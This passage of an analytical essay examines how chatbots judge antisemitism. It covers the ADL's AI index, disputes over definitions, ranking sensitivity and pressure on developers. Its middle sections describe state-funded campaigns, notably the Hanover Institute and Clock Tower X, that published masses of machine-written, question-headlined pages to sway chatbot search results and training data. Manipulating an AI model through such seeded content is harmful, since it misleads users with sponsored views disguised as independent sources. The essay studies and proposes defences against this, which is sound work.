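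Another approach avoids the dispute over Israel almost entirely by examining the traits chatbots associate with Jewish people. Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, reports that Israeli researchers found popular chatbots more likely to portray Jewish people as privileged and dominant, and less likely to portray them as warm. If models that do well on the ADL's anti-Jewish items also show fewer of these associations, that would be evidence of convergent validity.

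### The argument over the ADL's categories

The ADL has a good reason to test anti-Zionist content. A benchmark limited to the classic myths would have missed the models' weaker results on anti-Zionist ones. A model that recognises a lie about "Jews" but accepts the same lie about "Zionists" is easy to fool. Fortune (2026) reports that the ADL says it takes care not to treat general criticism of Israel as antisemitism. Keeping the categories separate at least lets readers who dispute a category set it aside.

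Critics object mainly to the ADL's view that vilifying Zionism is antisemitic. Fortune points out that some Jews criticize Zionism, and Gizmodo says that antisemitic and anti-Zionist rhetoric are different. Aryeh Tuchman, the former ADL researcher, makes a more practical criticism of the ADL's annual audit of incidents in the Nexus Center for Antisemitism Research's *Counting Antisemitic Incidents*, warning that readers who reject the ADL's definition may dismiss the whole dataset as biased. The same could happen to the AI index. An engineer who thinks the anti-Zionist items are political might also ignore the failures on Holocaust denial.

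Tuchman's centre belongs to the Nexus Project, which promotes a rival definition, but the centre's analysis also supports part of the ADL's case. It found 731 incidents in 2025 in which people apparently angry at Israel or Zionism harassed or assaulted Jews or damaged their property. Hostility to Zionism clearly sometimes becomes hostility to Jews, which is a reason to test how models handle anti-Zionist sentences, even though not all such sentences are antisemitic.

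### How a definition moves a count

The ADL's audit also shows how much a change of definition can alter a statistic. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the ADL began to count rallies with slogans such as "Zionism is terrorism" or "From the river to the sea", according to Lawfare. Jewish Currents' *Examining the ADL’s Antisemitism Audit* reports 8,873 incidents in 2023, 140 per cent more than the year before. Anti-Israel rallies accounted for 1,352 of the 2023 incidents.

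Antisemitic incidents rose steeply under either definition. Without any of those rallies, the total would have been 7,521, a rise of about 103 per cent. The rallies therefore account for roughly a quarter of the increase, and the new definition for less, because some of the rallies would have counted under the old one.

Comparisons between years are less reliable when the definition has changed. The ADL reported that campus incidents fell by 66 per cent in 2025 but were still nearly four times as common as in 2021. The 2024 and 2025 counts both used the broader rule, but the 2021 count predates it. Tuchman found 165 rallies among the 583 campus incidents of 2025. Leaving them all out would reduce the increase since 2021 from nearly four times to a little under three times.

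Nationwide in 2025, Tuchman counted 6,274 incidents, of which the ADL had classed 2,847 as related to Israel or Zionism. A reader who prefers the JDA would have reason to subtract only some of those 2,847. The 731 attacks on Jews over Israel are antisemitic under every definition, because the perpetrators held Jews responsible for what a state does. The main group in dispute is the roughly 790 incidents that consisted only of chants, signs or speeches at rallies. Even some of those, such as calls to kill Zionists, would trouble supporters of any definition. Removing all 790 would lower the total to about 5,480.

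The ADL's definition is also narrow in some respects. Matthew Boxer, interviewed for Jewish Currents' *The Numbers Game*, notes that the audit leaves out cases where an employer refuses time off for Jewish holidays, unless harassment is also involved. The Nexus Document's core definition, which includes systemic conditions, could cover those cases. A count based on it might therefore add some workplace incidents that the ADL omits and drop some rallies that the ADL includes.

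### Ranking the models again

The published overall scores are enough to work out how easily the index's ranking could change. Suppose the anti-Zionist category has weight *w*, and model A is ahead of model B by *d* points overall. If *z* is a model's score in that category, its score on everything else is

(overall − *w* × *z*) / (1 − *w*).

Dropping the category therefore puts B ahead of A if

*z*_A − *z*_B > *d* / *w*.

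If the three categories count equally (*w* = 1/3), the table shows how far ahead the higher-placed model would have to be on anti-Zionist content for the order to reverse.

| Pair | Overall gap | Lead needed to reverse the order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude over ChatGPT | 23 | More than 69 points |
| ChatGPT over DeepSeek | 7 | More than 21 |
| DeepSeek over Gemini | 1 | More than 3 |
| Gemini over Llama | 18 | More than 54 |
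| Llama over Grok | 10 | More than 30 |

Claude's first place is fairly safe. No possible set of category scores could put Grok ahead of it, because Grok would need a lead of more than 177 points on a 100-point scale. The order of DeepSeek and Gemini means very little, because a small difference on anti-Zionist items or chance alone could reverse it. With about 4,200 chats per model, chance could produce a two-point gap even if each chat were an independent pass or fail.

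Dropping the whole category is a crude remedy, though, because it also removes cases people agree on, such as the magazine cover. The next table uses invented figures to show how many of a benchmark's 90 items each model gets right when the answer key requires a refutation for every item.

| Model (invented) | Anti-Jewish, 30 items | Anti-Zionist, agreed, 12 items | Anti-Zionist, disputed, 18 items | Extremist, 30 items |
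|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| B | 28 | 11 | 3 | 24 |
| C | 27 | 3 | 8 | 26 |

Model A refutes nearly every claim about Jews or Israel. Model B refutes myths but usually explains both sides of a disputed claim. Model C often misses myths that mention Zionists instead of Jews.

| Items counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 | **77%** | 73% | 71% |
| Without the 18 disputed items | 74% | **88%** | 78% |
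| Without the whole anti-Zionist category | 70% | 87% | **88%** |

Each way of counting ranks a different model first. A reader who distrusts the anti-Zionist category and deletes it will choose model C, even though C misses nine of the 12 agreed myths about Zionists. To avoid that mistake, readers need separate results for the agreed and disputed items, which a benchmark's own categories may not provide.

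### What the test-makers should publish

A benchmark for a disputed category should include the full definition it uses, along with any rules its developers added for cases the definition leaves open. Citing the IHRA definition of antisemitism, for example, is not enough, because two teams can derive different rules from it.

Test-makers should also mark each item as agreed or disputed, name the definitions they compared, and report results for the two groups separately. Coders who know the rival definitions can sort the items, and the share of items they disagree about is worth publishing. A benchmark can still be large without the disputed items, as Halevy and colleagues' campus incidents show.

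On disputed items, a description of what the model did is more useful than a pass or a fail. For model B, the entry might read:

> The model scored 88% on the 72 agreed and extremist items. Of the 18 disputed items, it refuted 3 and explained the disagreement in the other 15. It ranked second of three when every item required a refutation, and first when the disputed items were left out.

Buyers can use the same benchmark entry whether they want refutations or explanations. The ranks show how much the result depends on the definition. If a model comes first under every reasonable way of counting, a buyer can choose it without taking a side on the definition.

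It is also good practice to publish the weights, the treatment of refusals, the grader's instructions, how often graders agreed, the model versions and the dates. This matters more when readers already suspect the test-makers of bias. Publishing every item would let developers train their models on the answers. Test-makers can instead hold most items back and publish a random few from each group, so that the public examples aren't all easy ones like Holocaust denial.

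The definition should appear next to the score, because other people will repeat the score without it. For example, the OECD's incident monitor lists the ADL's index under the title *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). The monitor's AI-generated summary, which doesn't represent the OECD's official views, reports that Grok came last but doesn't define antisemitism, so readers can't tell from it what the ADL counted as a correct answer.

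## Protecting the choice from pressure and manipulation

Outsiders can shift a model's default definition through rankings and public campaigns. A company whose chatbot comes last in a ranking, as Grok did in the ADL's, has a reason to change how the model handles antisemitism, even if it disagrees with the ranking's definition. Governments can also write rules for AI or threaten the companies that build it. Anyone can publish text that models will draw on, without the developer noticing.

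Published text can affect a model's answers through training or search. Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, so a view that appears on many pages can affect answers long after those pages are gone. A chatbot with a search tool also looks up pages while it answers. A single page published yesterday can affect those answers, particularly if few others address the user's exact question, but only while the search tool returns it.

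### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 a website calling itself the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing reports on Israel, Gaza and antisemitism. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) summarises a Guardian investigation that counted 124 reports, with more than 560,000 words in total, between 6 and 14 August. Seventy-three of them came out in two days. The site named no researchers and gave no address, and the Guardian found no sign that the institute existed as a legal entity anywhere. Almost every headline was a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?"

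The Israeli government paid for the site through a chain of contractors. Its advertising agency, LaPam, worked through the German branch of Havas Media, part of a French advertising group, and that branch hired Piro, a small New York agency. These details are public because the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who try to influence American opinion for a foreign government to register and file their contracts.

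The cost of the reports is less clear, but the better estimate is $100,000, or about $800 for each of the first 124 reports. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* says Piro received $900,000 for its work. That figure matches a work order of 30 April in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), but the order is for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot". It sets aside $400,000 for video production and mentions neither chatbots nor an institute. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes a second invoice, for $100,000 and two months of work. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* reports that Politico also found a $100,000 budget for the campaign that included the articles.

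Piro seems to have written for machines at least as much as for people. It sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", and 404 Media found a file on the site that helps language models read its content. The reports also look machine-written. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of them through a detector, which flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence. Detectors make mistakes, but it is hard to see how else a site with no visible staff could publish 354,000 words in two days.

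Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm was putting accurate, sourced facts on the public record to counter misinformation. Some of the reports contradict the Israeli government. One found little support for the theory, promoted by Prime Minister Netanyahu, that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents on campus. But the Guardian also found a pattern in the framing, with twenty reports responding to accusations of genocide or apartheid by noting that no court had issued a final verdict.

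### Clock Tower X, and whether any of it worked

Israel had already tried this on a larger scale. In 2025 it hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. In the contract, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, the firm promised websites and content that would deliver "framing results on GPT conversations", and it set up at least 11 sites. A work order that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June lists payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October, a total of $31.5 million, for work described as part of a national campaign against antisemitism. Only some of the money went on influencing chatbots, since ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) reports that the campaign also paid for text messages, advertising in conservative media and approaches to influencers.

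Journalists who tested whether chatbots used this material got conflicting results. In Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), a ChatGPT search using language from one of Parscale's sites cited none of his sites, and the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. A July investigation by Drop Site found the opposite. According to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's chatbot queries and training data concluded that the campaign was working.

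The Hanover tests conflict in the same way. Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity both cited the institute in answer to neutral questions. About a week later, Midlane (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity similar questions for *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, and none of them used it. Midlane adds that the Jerusalem Post found Perplexity relying heavily on Hanover when asked whether Israel's army is the most moral in the world.

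All these results can be true, because chatbots' answers change with the wording, the day and the pages a search returns. A few queries can show that a chatbot can cite a page, but not how often it does. A citation also doesn't show that the cited page changed the answer. To test that, someone would have to ask the same question many times with the page available and many times with it blocked, then compare the verdicts.

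Other evidence also suggests that the effect was small. Wullman's Hebrew article *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* (2026) says in its headline that the effort to influence ChatGPT failed, and reports that even official sources admit the results are far from impressive. *Inside Israel's costly US influence operation* (Eichner, 2026) concludes that Israel's wider spending failed to improve its image. Axios cites a Pew survey in which 60 per cent of Americans viewed Israel unfavourably, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. The polling is the weakest evidence, because the wars in Gaza and Iran could have moved public opinion far more than any chatbot did. A campaign might therefore shift a model's answers and still leave its sponsor less popular.

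### A cautious report built on one definition

The Hanover Institute's *Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?* (2026), which Piro filed with the Justice Department on 7 August, is more careful than the word "propaganda" suggests. It concludes that research does not settle whether anti-Zionism is antisemitism. It calls the link between antisemitism and hostility to Israel strong but conditional, and reports that openly antisemitic attitudes are more common on the right than on the left. A chatbot that repeated the paper's conclusion about statement 6, "Zionism is a form of nationalism, and I oppose it", would give a fairly good answer.

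Its figures, however, rely on studies of online posts that used the IHRA definition. It reports that 13.1 per cent of conversations mentioning Israel were antisemitic, and that the share reached 26.9 per cent in 1,500 comments on the Facebook pages of British media during the fighting of May 2021. Among those antisemitic comments, 27.9 per cent blamed Israel alone for the conflict, 7.7 per cent denied Jewish self-determination, 5.2 per cent made an apartheid comparison and 4.2 per cent a Nazi one. A coder following the JDA would not treat most of these as antisemitic on their face. If each of these comments was labelled antisemitic for one of these four reasons alone, removing them all would cut the British figure from 26.9 per cent to about 15. The real drop would be smaller, since many comments probably had more than one antisemitic feature.

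The Hanover report admits this limit. It calls IHRA "widely used but contested" and adds that another framework could draw the line differently. But it doesn't name the JDA or the Nexus Document, so readers and models can't learn from it what the other frameworks are. A chatbot asked how common antisemitism is in discussions of Israel may also drop the caveat, quoting "26.9 per cent" without the definition or the fact that the comments came from one moment during a war.

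Repetition makes this worse. The Guardian found 454 citations of the study behind the British figure across 88 Hanover reports. A model that retrieved ten of those reports could treat them as ten independent sources that agree, even though they share a publisher and rely on the same study.

### Governments as customers and as critics

Governments can influence a model openly through what they buy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI", which requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave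 agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, so contracts signed in late 2026 should include the requirement.

The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of ideology and doesn't mention antisemitism. Supporters of the JDA would say that a model that silently applies the IHRA definition isn't ideologically neutral, and supporters of IHRA would say the same of a model that silently applies the JDA. The order's exception for judgements that users can see would cover an answer such as "Under the IHRA definition, this may be antisemitic." That wording also suits an agency that has to consider IHRA when it enforces civil rights law. But officials may treat a definition they like as neutral and one they dislike as ideology. A developer with a large federal contract may then change its default for everyone, because keeping a separate government version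 is expensive.

Threats are harder to justify than purchasing rules. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after several chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the answers might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records. The ranking was a poor answer, because any such ranking depends on what counts as antisemitism and how to weigh words against policies. But a company that fears an investigation will train its model to give whichever ranking the official prefers, or to refuse the question. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the US Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views on the government's behalf. That gives developers a defence in court, but many would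 rather change a model than pay for a lawsuit.

### Which sources Wikipedia accepts

Some of the pressure falls on the sources that models use, such as Wikipedia, which developers train on and chatbots often search. In June 2024 its volunteer editors declared the ADL "generally unreliable" on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, largely because they thought it treated too much criticism of Israel as antisemitism. More than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, replied that volunteers make such decisions.

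Each side has accused the other of organised editing on Wikipedia. In 2024 reporters described volunteers coordinating changes to articles in a chat channel of the activist group Tech for Palestine. In March 2025 the ADL alleged that at least 30 editors were working together to slant articles against Israel. Wikipedia's arbitration committee had by then barred eight editors from the topic. In August 2025 two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into bias on the site and asked for information that could identify editors.

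The editors' decision about the ADL can reasonably be defended because they argued in public, under written rules, and anyone can read the discussion and ask to reopen it. But the editors are anonymous and chose themselves, so a determined group can outnumber people with less time. Wikipedia's judgment that the ADL is unreliable came out of a dispute that was partly over the definition of antisemitism. A developer whose model drops the ADL only because of that judgment has adopted one side's view of the definition through Wikipedia.

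### Advocacy or manipulation?

People who care about a definition are entitled to argue for it. In *How You Can Help Train Major AI Platforms to Tell the Truth*, Pomerantz urges readers to use clear, logical replies to correct chatbots that get Israel wrong. Pomerantz probably overrates the effect, because a correction mostly changes one conversation unless the company later trains on it. But the appeal is open, and an anti-Zionist group could publish the same advice.

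A good test of an effort to influence the choice is whether it would still work if everyone knew who was behind it. The ADL puts its name on its AI index, and the name is part of what makes the index influential. The Hanover Institute depended on looking like an independent research body, and its site at first claimed to have no external funding, according to *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026).

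Parscale answers such criticism by saying that the filings disclose everything. Hanover's pages also carry a notice at the bottom naming Piro, Havas and LaPam. This disclosure is much better than a secret operation, and it is why so much is known about the two campaigns. But the notice helps only a person who scrolls down to it. When a chatbot writes "according to the Hanover Institute for Public Policy", the user doesn't see the notice.

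The test shouldn't depend on whether the content is true or whose side it helps. *Incident 1659*, the AI Incident Database's entry on Hanover, lists the Pravda network, which allegedly seeds AI models with Russian disinformation, as a similar case. Hanover's reports cite real studies, so the two differ greatly in accuracy, but both try to make one sponsor look like many independent voices. A hundred unsigned websites arguing that anti-Zionism is never antisemitic would do the same, even if every sentence on them were defensible.

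A well-argued essay gives a developer a reason to reconsider a definition, but 100 copies of it give no more reason than one. The threat of losing a contract gives no reason to think the definition is wrong. A developer can ask whether it would make the same change, on the same evidence, if the other side had requested it. If it would change the default on statement 6 after a letter from a foreign ministry, but not after an equally well-argued letter from a Palestinian organisation, it is responding to the ministry's power.

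### Safeguards and how they fail

The simplest protection is to record who proposed each written definition, which alternatives the developer considered, who approved it and whether anyone outside the company asked for it. This works for a moderation rulebook or a behaviour specification, but not for a default that a model learned from billions of pages, because nobody chose that default and it has no single origin.

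A developer can still watch that default for changes. For example, it could ask a model about statement 6 a hundred times each month without supplying a definition, first with web search off and then with it on.

| Month (invented figures) | "Antisemitic", search off | "Antisemitic", search on |
|---|---|---|
| July | 20 | 22 |
| August | 21 | 45 |

The model itself has hardly changed, so the August jump probably comes from the pages that search returned, which the developer can read. If the figure had also jumped with search off, the developer would look at new training data or instructions. The method detects sudden shifts better than slow ones, and it can't show which month's figure was right.

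If a company publishes changes to its definitions and the requests it receives from governments, outsiders can see patterns that no single change reveals. Publication also makes it riskier to threaten the company privately. However, officials may forbid disclosure, and a company that gives in has little desire to publicize it. Publication can also invite more pressure by showing campaigners which requests succeeded.

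Chatbots can also count independent sources instead of pages. If a search returns six pages from one sponsor and four from unrelated publishers, counting pages gives the sponsor 60 per cent of the evidence, while counting each source once gives it 20 per cent. Pages that all cite one study should likewise count as one source. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources and works to make them rarer, but a sponsor can also gain weight by publishing many well-sourced pages.

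Independence is hard to establish when a sponsor hides its role. Piro filed its contracts, but a less scrupulous operation would not. Favouring old and well-known publishers would exclude many fake institutes, but it would also exclude a new Palestinian research group or a small Jewish magazine. If the only page that answers a user's question comes from a campaign, weighting sources will not help, and the chatbot should tell the user that it found only one source and who paid for it.

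Outside reviewers can check the rest if they see the records, the monthly tests and the requests that the company turned down. A panel should include people who favour each of the main definitions, and it should publish its disagreements. Lobbyists will target the panel too, and a company that appoints and pays its reviewers can replace those it finds inconvenient. Fixed terms and a published reason for every dismissal would make it harder to remove reviewers quietly.
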